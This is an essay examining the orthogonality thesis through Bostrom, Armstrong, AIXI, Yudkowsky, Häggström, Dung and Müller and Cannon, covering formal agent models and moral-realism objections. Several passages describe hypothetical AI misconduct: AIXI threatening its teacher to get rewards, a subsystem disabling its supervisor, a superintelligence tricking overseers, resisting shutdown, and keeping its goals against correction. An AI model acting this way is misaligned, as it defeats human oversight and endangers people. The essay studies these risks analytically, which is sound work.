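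Suppose such a program runs a factory for three days. The factory's only machine is worn out and makes 100 boxes a day of either paperclips or surgical needles. Repairing the machine would take all of the first day, but it would then make 400 boxes a day.

| Plan | Predicted result | Score if U counts paperclips | Score if U counts needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips for three days | 300 boxes of paperclips | 300 | 0 |
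| Repair, then make paperclips | 800 boxes of paperclips | 800 | 0 |
| Make needles for three days | 300 boxes of needles | 0 | 300 |
| Repair, then make needles | 800 boxes of needles | 0 | 800 |

With either utility function, the program shows the same foresight, giving up a day's production to get more later. This foresight is the kind of thing Bostrom means by intelligence.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivially true of machines with a separate utility function, but he points out that many systems, including people and neural networks, don't have one. In a neural network, the same connections may encode both what the system is trying to do and what it knows, so there may be no separate goal for a programmer to swap. This doesn't affect the claim about possibility, which needs only one suitable design for each goal.

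A more serious worry is that the program in the factory has only four plans to compare. A planner in the real world has far too many to check, so it needs shortcuts for finding promising ones, and good shortcuts may depend on the goal. If someone changed a chess program's goal to losing as fast as possible, its shortcuts for choosing which moves to examine would be little help, and it would have to learn new ones. To extend the argument from the factory to superintelligence, we need a planner that could learn to pursue any goal in an unfamiliar world.

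### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised a mathematical model of such a planner, called AIXI. At each step *k* of its life, which lasts *m* steps, AIXI takes an action *aₖ* and receives an observation *oₖ* and a reward *rₖ*, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing actions in one line:

*aₖ* = argmax(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

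The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₘrₘ*.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the world that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. *U* is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), not a utility function. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and shorter programs get more weight. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. AIXI drops any program that doesn't reproduce what it has seen so far.

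The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. Each Σ to their left averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" selects AIXI's best response. They alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. "Argmax" gives the action that leads to the highest total, rather than the total itself.

The reward therefore appears twice in the formula. Each program has to reproduce it, which is how AIXI learns what earns rewards, and AIXI maximises the total in square brackets. If we wanted AIXI to make paperclips, we could give it a reward of 1 for each one, and we could reward needles instead without changing the formula. Armstrong concludes that an agent like AIXI could pursue any goal that we can measure.

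AIXI isn't completely neutral between goals, though. It initially assigns a higher probability to simple rules for giving out rewards than to complicated ones (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). It would therefore tend to need more evidence to learn a complicated rule.

AIXI also pursues the rewards rather than the paperclips. If it found an easier way to get rewards, it would stop making paperclips, and Hutter lists threatening its teacher as one thing it might do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a computable version of AIXI can have goals only about its own inputs, and that it would be hard to adapt it to have goals about, say, the number of diamonds in the world.

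Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly remove this restriction. They replace the total reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal way to act exists for any continuous function of this kind, where continuous roughly means that a long enough part of the history almost determines the score. The goal of lighting a lamp infinitely many times isn't continuous, because no finite number of lightings gets any closer to it. For such goals, there is often no optimal way to act. But the utility function still depends only on what the agent does and observes, so a perfect illusion of a paperclip would count as much as a real one.

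AIXI can't exist in our universe. Hutter calls it only "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could approach AIXI's choice without ever being able to confirm that it had reached it. Programs can approximate AIXI. One learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. Since no computer could simulate AIXI, it can't consider itself part of the world. A newer version of the theory deals with this, but we can learn little from the original formula about a machine that people could damage, move or reprogram.

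### How good is AIXI?

Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible agent in theory, whatever its rewards are for. Later work makes this doubtful. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so AIXI's initial beliefs depend on which universal Turing machine we choose. This choice matters little when the task is only to predict a sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine then changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it has to act and may never take the actions that would correct its initial beliefs.

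Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can turn out. They pick an arbitrary way of behaving, and then a machine that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never get any reward again if it behaves differently. Suppose that rewards average between 0 and 1, and AIXI thinks the odds are ten to one that this punishment is real. It then expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from behaving differently, because it would get a reward only if the punishment weren't real. As long as it expects more than that from the chosen behavior, it sticks to it and never finds out that there was no punishment. In one of their examples, AIXI keeps predicting only every third digit correctly in a string of zeros and ones, which is worse than guessing at random.

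We can't just insist on a more natural machine, because nobody has satisfactorily defined one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

This weakens Armstrong's use of AIXI, but it doesn't link intelligence to any particular goal, because a bad choice of machine could ruin AIXI just as easily if its rewards were for needles. The mathematics does establish that, for each suitable goal and set of initial beliefs, some way of acting is best by the standard of those beliefs. That supports the claim about logical possibility, though an agent that acts this way on terrible beliefs is intelligent only in a weak sense.

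### Measuring intelligence across goals

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same framework to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

intelligence of *π* = Σ *w*(*ν*) × *V*(*π*, *ν*), summed over all environments *ν*

where *π* is the agent's way of choosing actions, *V* is the reward it can expect in an environment, and *w* gives simpler environments more weight.

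Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent but rejected the idea because it would limit the agent to that goal. Instead, each environment rewards different things. They compare this to training an animal. A dog's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, because it always wants treats, but we can teach it all sorts of tricks by choosing what to give it treats for.

This makes the measure a poor test of an agent that has only one goal and doesn't care about rewards. Suppose there are just two environments, each with a weight of ½. One rewards making paperclips and the other rewards making needles. An agent that seeks rewards and is good at making both could get 1 in each, for a score of 1. A paperclip maximiser could get 1 in the first and 0 in the second, for a score of ½, even with perfect planning. Across all possible environments, most of which don't reward paperclips, it might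 do very badly.

Leike and Hutter describe an even clearer case, an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score, even though scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high. The measure therefore combines how well an agent can plan with whether it wants what the test rewards. Bostrom's thesis requires a measure of planning alone. We could get closer to one by scoring each agent by its own utility function in environments with different obstacles.

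We could also promise the paperclip maximiser a paperclip for every point it scored. If it believed us, it would start making needles. A good planner can adopt almost any goal as a means to something it already wants, and Armstrong and Yudkowsky both try to draw a conclusion about final goals from this fact.

### Armstrong's exclusions and challenges

Armstrong grants that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like Bostrom's example of wanting to be stupid, and it is hard to see how an agent with that goal would have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was couldn't do much to achieve it. Armstrong excludes both kinds but keeps logically impossible goals, because an agent can try to achieve something without knowing that it can't be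 done.

These exclusions don't rule out goals like counting sand or making paperclips. The exclusion of overly complex goals doesn't rule out human values either. Nobody has managed to write those values down in full, but people use them, so they can't be too complicated for an intelligent agent to use.

If the remaining thesis is false, there must be some goal G that no efficient agent in our world could have. Armstrong lists what else a person who believes this would have to accept:

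- A being with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail if it tried to design an efficient agent with goal G.
- Human beings would also fail, even if they were highly motivated and had a million years.
- A wealthy human society that was determined to achieve G couldn't do it, and neither could any society of aliens.
- No course of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

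Armstrong says these all follow from the first claim, that no such agent could exist, and he lists them to show how much that claim implies. But most of them won't trouble anyone who already believes it, just as someone who thinks perpetual motion machines are impossible already expects that nobody could build one in a million years.

The claim about a human society is harder to accept, because we know a lot about what people can do. They will make almost anything for money or to save their lives. G would then be only a means, so Armstrong tries to turn it into a final goal. He imagines a gunman forcing someone to work for G, then combines the two in one machine. A simple part of the machine checks for progress toward G and punishes the rest if there is none. The rest is as intelligent as a human and wants only to survive.

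Armstrong loosely defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, the whole machine has G as a goal. A philosopher who thinks that final goals must seem good to the agent could reply that the machine is only a frightened agent with a cruel supervisor. The difference could also matter in practice, because the intelligent part would have a strong reason to disable the supervisor if it could. Armstrong accepts that a vastly superhuman AI might trick any overseers, however careful.

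His case for machines of human intelligence doesn't depend on this trick. If we could copy a human brain into a computer, we could build an AI with any goal that somebody has had, including some very odd ones. To get a goal that nobody has had, he suggests taking a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives she never sees, and replacing "saving lives" with "making paperclips". He admits that this is speculative.

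### The oracle

For superintelligence, Armstrong's main argument involves an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to a much simpler agent that wants paperclips. The agent asks the oracle which action would lead to the most paperclips, then takes that action. Together they form a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips. We could give the simple agent any other goal, so anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle.

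If the agent asks the oracle only about plans it thinks of itself, it will miss any plan that only a superintelligence would come up with. It can't ask about every possible plan either. With ten options at each of twenty steps there are 10²⁰ plans, and asking about them all would take about three million years at a million questions a second. The agent should therefore ask which plan would make the most paperclips. But an oracle that can answer that question for any goal is already a planner with a replaceable scoring rule, like the program in the factory.

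A critic could also say that anything clever enough to be an oracle would have goals of its own, and might give misleading answers to serve them. Armstrong replies that every superintelligence has to predict and compare the results of its actions, and he finds it hard to believe that this ability would work only for certain goals. This is plausible, but we still wouldn't know how to get honest answers from a system with this ability.

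Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that people build. They might all end up with one of a few goals, or there might just be large categories of goals that none of them could have. The first would be very surprising. Designers who suspected it would happen could try to prevent it, and Armstrong quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments are less effective against the second. Whether a superintelligence would keep a goal its designers gave it is a separate question.

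He claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved anything about the agents people could build. He thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't give a system good goals.

### Is a strange goal any harder to pursue?

In his main argument for the strong form, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would remember to grow food, and we would fund physics research if we thought it would lead to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same factual questions about how many paperclips a course of action would produce and which course would produce a lot. Yudkowsky thinks that wanting the paperclips shouldn't make these questions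 any harder to answer. The agent also wouldn't need to be curious for curiosity's sake, because it could see as well as we can that physics is useful.

We could not achieve some goals however much the alien paid us. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. According to the strong form of the thesis, only obstacles like this can stop an agent from pursuing a goal, and they would also stop someone pursuing it for money.

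The alien example does make it hard to believe that planning for paperclips is difficult. But the people who take the money became good at planning by having ordinary human interests, and they still have those interests. Yudkowsky recognises that his claim would be false if, for instance, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are.

He also mentions that the number of possible minds is enormous. If a million bits were enough to describe a mind, there would be 2^1,000,000 descriptions, and a claim that no mind has a certain goal would have that many chances to be wrong. He accepts that the argument is weak on its own. It would equally suggest that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter points out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorisations.

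Yudkowsky thinks his other arguments don't have this problem. A mind that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount its paperclips, while a mind that preferred paperclips to people could still count correctly. This difference is real, and it is essentially the separation between P and U in the factory program.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubts that the separation can be complete. In the comments on Arbital, he argues that in an efficient system, even small pieces of behaviour might have to reflect the system's goal. A system with a complicated goal would then have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal. A system might also have to spend some effort on keeping its internal processes from pursuing goals of their own, such as copying themselves, and a system whose only goal was to spread would need less of this effort.

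How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, where luck typically makes a project between half and twice as productive as expected. If one project is 5 per cent less productive because of its goal, it still has about a 48 per cent chance of being ahead. He calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic.

Christiano also thinks that if the strong form fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. This would weaken the hope that the thesis is false because intelligent machines would turn out to be kind. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has a proof. Yudkowsky can point to mathematical descriptions of agents that work with any utility function, but as of 2017 the most advanced of these needed an impossible amount of computing time, so they can't show that a strange goal would be no handicap to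 an agent that has to be efficient.

### What if Hume was wrong about motivation?

Someone could accept that planning works for any goal and still think that a superintelligence would acquire new motives by learning. For example, coming to believe that suffering is bad might be enough to make it want to prevent suffering. The Humean theory of motivation rules this out, because on that theory a belief motivates only together with a desire. But Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

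An agent might have a desire so strong that it always outweighs any motivation its beliefs produce. The machine that counts sand might see a swimmer drowning, believe that it ought to help, feel some inclination to, and carry on counting. That alone would make the machine dangerous to rely on. But counting would no longer be its only motivation, and it might throw the swimmer a rope if that didn't interfere with the count. So if such agents are possible, a superintelligence could still be devoted to counting sand, but it doesn't follow that it could be indifferent to everything else.

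Alternatively, a very intelligent agent might never acquire these beliefs. The sand counter has to predict what people will call cruel in order to keep them off its beach, but perhaps it can do this without itself judging anything to be cruel. Whether a superintelligence could overlook moral truths, if there are any, is a large and separate question.

Third, Bostrom suggests that a machine could be so unlike us that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory of what human beliefs can do might then not apply to it. An opponent could reply that anything a machine uses to predict the world is a belief in the relevant sense.

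None of this shows that an agent with an arbitrary goal is possible. Bostrom's suggestions only rebut the claim that refuting Hume would refute the thesis. The factory program is a simpler example of his point. Its predictions don't lead it to do anything until they are combined with a utility function, and no change in its predictions can alter that function, so the Humean theory is true of this program even if it is false of people.

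## If there are moral truths, would a superintelligence act on them?

The factory program would keep its goal whatever it learned, but people often seem to change what they want when their moral beliefs change. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong will usually want to eat less of it. If there are moral truths, and learning them has this effect on anyone intelligent enough, a superintelligence might give up making paperclips for moral reasons. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism as one of four challenges to the orthogonality thesis and related claims about what AI would want, but finds none of them conclusive.

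### From moral truths to moral behaviour

The argument goes like this:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. It is possible to find out what they are.
3. A superintelligence would find them out, and would therefore judge that it ought to do what they require.
4. Anyone who judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would do what morality requires.

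Premise 1 is moral realism, and premise 4 is a form of moral internalism. Externalists reject premise 4. They think a person can sincerely judge that she ought to keep a promise and feel no inclination to keep it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why the argument needs something like premise 4. A superintelligence that wants only to win at Go could work out that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or leave less pleasure in the world. It could accept both claims and carry on, because it cares only about Go. Even if one of these claims stated the true morality, the machine would not act differently unless knowing a moral truth affects an agent differently from knowing other truths.

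As it stands, the argument isn't valid, because people don't do everything they are moved to do. Suppose a superintelligence that wants paperclips has to choose a site for a factory. It could make 1,000 boxes a day on a site where a village stands, or 900 on an empty one. It judges that it ought to spare the village, so by premise 4 it has some motivation to do so. Premise 4 implies that it would give up some output to act rightly, but doesn't specify how much. If it would give up at most 50 boxes a day, it will destroy the village, because sparing it means making 100 fewer. If it would give up 200, it will build on the empty site.

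To make the argument valid, we have to replace premise 4 with a stronger claim:

4*. Anyone who judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it more strongly than to do anything else.

Häggström asks for an internalism that "compels" a sufficiently intelligent agent to act morally, but few philosophers use "internalism" to mean anything so strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) traces this strong version to J. L. Mackie's reading of Plato, on which we can trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this view. They accept that someone can see what they ought to do and still be too tempted, depressed or weak-willed to do it.

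Mackie thought objective values would need this power over anyone who knew them. Since nothing else in the world is like that, he concluded there are no such values. Realists usually answer that moral truths needn't have so much power, but nobody who relies on 4* can give that answer.

### How popular are the premises?

Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the main premises are reasonably popular with metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. His figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. They count everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and some respondents chose more than one answer.

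| Question | View the argument needs | Opposing view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there moral truths? | Realism, 65.35% | Anti-realism, 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Internalism, 41.18% | Externalism, 44.80% | 16.74% |

The survey didn't ask whether we can know moral truths, but Dung says scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.

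The argument needs both realism and internalism. If views on the two were independent, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung cautions that his figures don't show how the two views are correlated, but he thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. It could be as low as 6 or 7 per cent, the smallest overlap the figures allow. Philosophers in general are also divided. Among the 1,429 who answered PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* question, 41 per cent favoured internalism, 39 per cent favoured externalism and 12 per cent were undecided. Since hardly anyone thinks moral motivation always outweighs other motives, these internalists presumably accept premise 4 but not 4*.

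Realists have a reason to be wary of internalism, the view that moral judgements always motivate. If internalism is true, and beliefs never motivate without a separate desire, as the Humean theory says, then moral judgements can't be beliefs. They must express desires or similar attitudes, and there may be no moral facts.

David Brink, a realist, avoids this conclusion by rejecting internalism. He thinks moral judgements reliably move people because of attitudes, such as sympathy, that may be rooted deep in human nature. A superintelligence needn't have any sympathy, so his kind of realism gives us no reason to expect it to behave well. John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy instead reject the Humean theory, and hold that a moral belief can move someone by itself. Their view gives much more support to the hope that knowledge would make a machine moral.

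### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who speaks accurately about right and wrong but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on our duties to strangers and gives her friends sound moral advice, but has never felt any inclination to help anybody. Externalists think such a person is clearly possible, so they reject premise 4. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also cite everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression.

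Internalists usually reply that the professor doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to help. Perhaps she doesn't fully grasp what "ought" means. Or she may use it in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, as an unrepentant criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might tell the judge that what he did was "wrong".

Dung observes that internalists who say this still accept that someone could have all the professor's learning and all her indifference. They deny only that such a person would be making real moral judgements. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not about what a clever system will come to want. Similarly, someone who takes a wage doesn't count as a volunteer, but that definition doesn't make anyone turn down their wages. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies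 that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is not comforting.

If Dung is right about internalism, premise 3 is doubtful. A superintelligence could surely learn to say which acts are wrong as reliably as the professor can. But it sincerely judges an act to be wrong only if it has some motivation to avoid it. So we can't assume that it makes such judgements without also assuming the motivation that the argument was meant to establish.

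Some people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, somewhat resemble the professor. According to Adina Roskies, they do normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgements match other people's, but they have particular difficulty acting on their own. Their skin also doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli, which she takes as evidence that they lack motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may lack moral concepts, may be using moral words in Hare's sense, or may be motivated after all. The first two replies would save internalism, but they wouldn't support premise 3, because the patients would then have normal intelligence and no sincere moral judgements.

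### Conditions that a machine might not meet

To make his own task harder, Dung assumes a strong form of internalism and argues that even then a superintelligence needn't be moral. Many internalists accept only a conditional form, on which someone who judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it if she is, for instance, psychologically normal, morally perceptive or practically rational.

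A machine could easily fail to be psychologically normal by human standards. Practical rationality, the condition Michael Smith used in *The Moral Problem*, is more promising. But Roskies objects that if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, the internalist's claim is true by definition. We would then have to show that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense, which is no easier than showing that its moral judgements would motivate it. If practical rationality just means skill at finding means to ends, a superintelligence would have it, but we would have no reason to think that its moral judgements would motivate it.

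Other internalists loosen the connection between moral judgement and motivation further. They have in mind people like an aid worker who decides after twenty years that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help the poor, but this no longer moves her. On one view, her judgement counts as moral because similar judgements moved her in the past. Jon Tresan considers a version on which someone's belief is a moral belief only if beliefs like it motivate people in their community. A machine that learned about morality from us might then have genuine moral beliefs even if it were the only one among us not motivated by them.

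### Would it discover what is worth pursuing?

A view like McDowell's is harder for Dung to answer. Dung says that what the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence. But philosophers who think moral beliefs motivate by themselves generally regard a failure to be moved as a failure to understand something. On their view, if the professor really understood what a stranger's hunger was like and why it mattered, she would want to help. One might expect a superintelligence to understand such things better than we do.

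The comparison with mathematics makes it more persuasive that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths there are. It would have to know a lot of mathematics, although nobody learns mathematics by observing numbers. It would also know that nobody can be both married and a bachelor. If there are moral truths, we presumably discover them by thinking too, and it would be odd for a mind that surpassed us in every other kind of reasoning to fail at this one. It might then discover that some ends, such as filling the world with paperclips, aren't worth pursuing.

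Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that never discovers moral truths does little to show that a superintelligence would miss them. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution, but we don't expect a superintelligence to deny it. There is also some precedent for minds abandoning goals they started with. Evolution shaped our desires according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, but people reflect on those desires and reject some of them.

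Dung mentions another precedent, suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception), though much of the German population did. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. Some of the scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and had obvious reasons to oppose Hitler. Most presumably also cared about other people to begin with, which a paperclip maximiser does not.

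Mathematics is a good model for premises 2 and 3 but not for premise 4, because learning that there are infinitely many prime numbers doesn't make anybody want anything. If moral truths are like mathematical truths in this way, a superintelligence could know all of them without being motivated to act on them.

A defender of the argument from discovery can reply that truths about what is worth pursuing differ from other truths because they answer the question an agent asks when deciding what to do. If a woman wonders whether to spend her life making paperclips and concludes that it would be worthless, it would be strange for her to go ahead. This reply is convincing for an agent that chooses its ends by asking what is worth doing. But the factory program only searches for the plan that will produce the most boxes, and it can find that plan without ever evaluating whether boxes are worth having.

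A planner also needs moral truths less than mathematical ones. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a machine that made arithmetic errors would miscount its paperclips. To avoid trouble with people, it would have to predict what they will call wrong, but it could do this without knowing whether they are right, just as someone can predict what an astrologer will say without knowing whether astrology is true. Mathematicians discover truths that help no one's plans, and a superintelligence might explore ethics in the same spirit. We would still need some reason to think that it would do so, and that its reasoning would lead it to the truth rather than to a coherent but false view like Caligula's.

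In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) calls it "natural alignment" when an AI comes to share our values because it has discovered them for itself. She thinks this is possible, but not if people try to control the AI by force, since it wouldn't willingly follow norms that people were using to suppress it. This prediction may be sensible, but it fits badly with 4*. If knowing that lying is wrong were enough to make an agent honest, the agent would stay honest even when other people had bad motives for wanting it to be.

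### A missing faculty

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully comprehends them must be motivated to act on them. His reason is that a system might be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully.

He doesn't specify the faculty, but the capacity to feel is one candidate. A colour-blind greengrocer with a light meter could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones without knowing what red looks like. Similarly, a machine that had never felt pain might predict when people will scream and how much they will pay to make the pain stop, without grasping what is so bad about agony. McDowell could say that the machine had missed something important, but the machine wouldn't need it to carry out its plans.

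A superintelligence might work out that agony is bad without feeling any, or alter itself so that it could feel agony. But Bostrom's argument requires only one possible planner that does neither. A planner that wanted paperclips would have no reason to give itself the ability to feel agony unless it expected to make more paperclips as a result.

Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) lists moral reasoning and the intention to do what is right as separate capacities. Lu argues that an AI would need both, and the ability to revise its moral views, to have an ethics of its own. Lu also warns that theories about human morality may need substantial revision before they apply to machines. Internalists can't easily agree that their theory might hold only for humans, since they present it as a necessary truth about anyone who makes moral judgements.

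Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish general intelligence from merely instrumental intelligence, and they expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics too. If we defined "superintelligence" to include being good at ethics, Bostrom's planner would not count as one, but it would plan just as well.

### Which moral views would refute the thesis?

Realism and ordinary internalism aren't enough to refute the orthogonality thesis. Someone who wanted to show that no superintelligence could pursue a particular goal would need to establish all of the following:

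- There are moral truths, and they forbid pursuing that goal.
- Nothing can plan as well as a superintelligence without fully understanding these truths.
- Fully understanding them always brings motivation to act on them.
- This motivation always outweighs every other.

If all four claims are necessary truths, a superintelligence that pursues the forbidden goal is logically impossible, so even Bostrom's claim is false for that goal. But the second claim might be true only because the laws of nature ensure that every physical mind that learns to plan so well also comes to understand morality. Bostrom would then still be right that such a superintelligence is logically possible, but Armstrong would be wrong that one could exist in our universe. If good planners merely tend to understand morality, both could be right, though we should expect fewer superintelligences with terrible goals.

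Without the last claim, the most we could conclude is that a superintelligence would never want only paperclips. The PhilPapers questions about realism and internalism don't measure how many philosophers accept the second claim, and almost none accept the last. Häggström doubts that all the claims are true, but he thinks we should give the combination some probability, which makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

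If a superintelligence acted on moral truths, the range of final goals it could have would depend on what morality requires. Häggström mentions that the true morality might leave some choices open, and a superintelligence could then count grains of sand whenever it had no duty to do anything else. A more demanding morality might leave it no time for that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would follow if we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. He suggested a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way to us.

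## Would a more intelligent agent revise its final goals?

People sometimes give up a final goal after thinking it over, whether or not any moral truth guides them. Rawls's grass counter might wonder whether counting blades of grass is worth a lifetime, decide that it isn't, and take up the piano instead. If he can change his goal this way, it seems odd that a much more intelligent machine could go on making paperclips forever.

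### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection. They set out the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

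They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The argument would then be like saying that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. In premise 1, they think, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the abilities that people have but to a greater degree. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, a skill at finding means to goals that somebody else has fixed. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a general intelligence should be able to as well, and premise 2 would not be true of it.

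Müller and Cannon doubt that the argument can use instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs that play Go far better than any human threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that thought as widely as the general should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no reason why it would think about bribery or being turned off but not about what matters more than winning.

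Müller and Cannon's general is a poor example for their purpose. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, a Go program that learned about electricity and bribes would have more moves to choose from, but it would still choose by the same standard. They also mention an adult playing chess with a young child who decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. That looks more like a change of goal, but the adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game.

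Häggström answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, since a high enough level of it is just what a machine would need to turn the world into paperclips. He also argues that the Go program could have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say it is supposed to lack. It could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it might not conclude so, because intelligence also keeps us from believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone isn't bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon presumably mean something else, such as "leads to more suffering", but the program could accept that killing everyone is bad in that sense and still have no motive to hold back.

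Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to adopt better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but never act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with the fact that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström himself rules out the first, because a superintelligence could think about anything we can, and the last, because a goal it never acted on wouldn't be its goal. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design, but he thinks that when it did, it would nearly always keep them.

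An agent can reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it. A mother can understand the question of whether to stop caring about her children. She would sleep better and have more money if she stopped, but stopping would go against what she wants. When people revise their goals, it is often because one goal conflicts with another, as Müller and Cannon point out. A machine with a single final goal has no such conflict.

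Müller and Cannon consider the suggestion that a superintelligence might see that its goal was bad but have no motivation to change it. They object that anyone who says this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But such a machine would be highly intelligent, even in their general sense, and have a bad goal, which is a combination the thesis allows.

### Why keep a goal?

Häggström expects final goals to last mainly because of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still pursues them later, so it has an instrumental reason not to change them. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips expects to run for ten more years, and someone suggests that it should care about preserving forests instead. It will make 1,000 boxes of paperclips a year if it keeps its goal, but only the 50 a year it needs for its forestry records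 if it switches.

| Choice | Boxes of paperclips in ten years | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 10,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the forest goal | 500 | 20,000 |

The machine still has its paperclip goal when it decides whether to switch, so it compares how many paperclips each option would produce and keeps its goal. A machine that already cared about forests would compare the hectares of forest, and would have an equally good reason not to adopt the paperclip goal. Greater intelligence would help either machine predict these outcomes more accurately, but the machine would still need a goal to choose between them.

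The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see past its narrow view and recognize that forests are worth more than office supplies. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. The goal must have been something like making paperclips until the machine found a goal that was worthier by some more basic standard. But we can redescribe any change of goal this way afterwards, so nothing could ever count as an agent revising its final goal because it had found a better one. Häggström admits that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of this kind is possible. The factory program has such a goal, since nothing it learns can alter its utility function. But we can't infer from one simple design that every intelligent machine's goal would be equally fixed.

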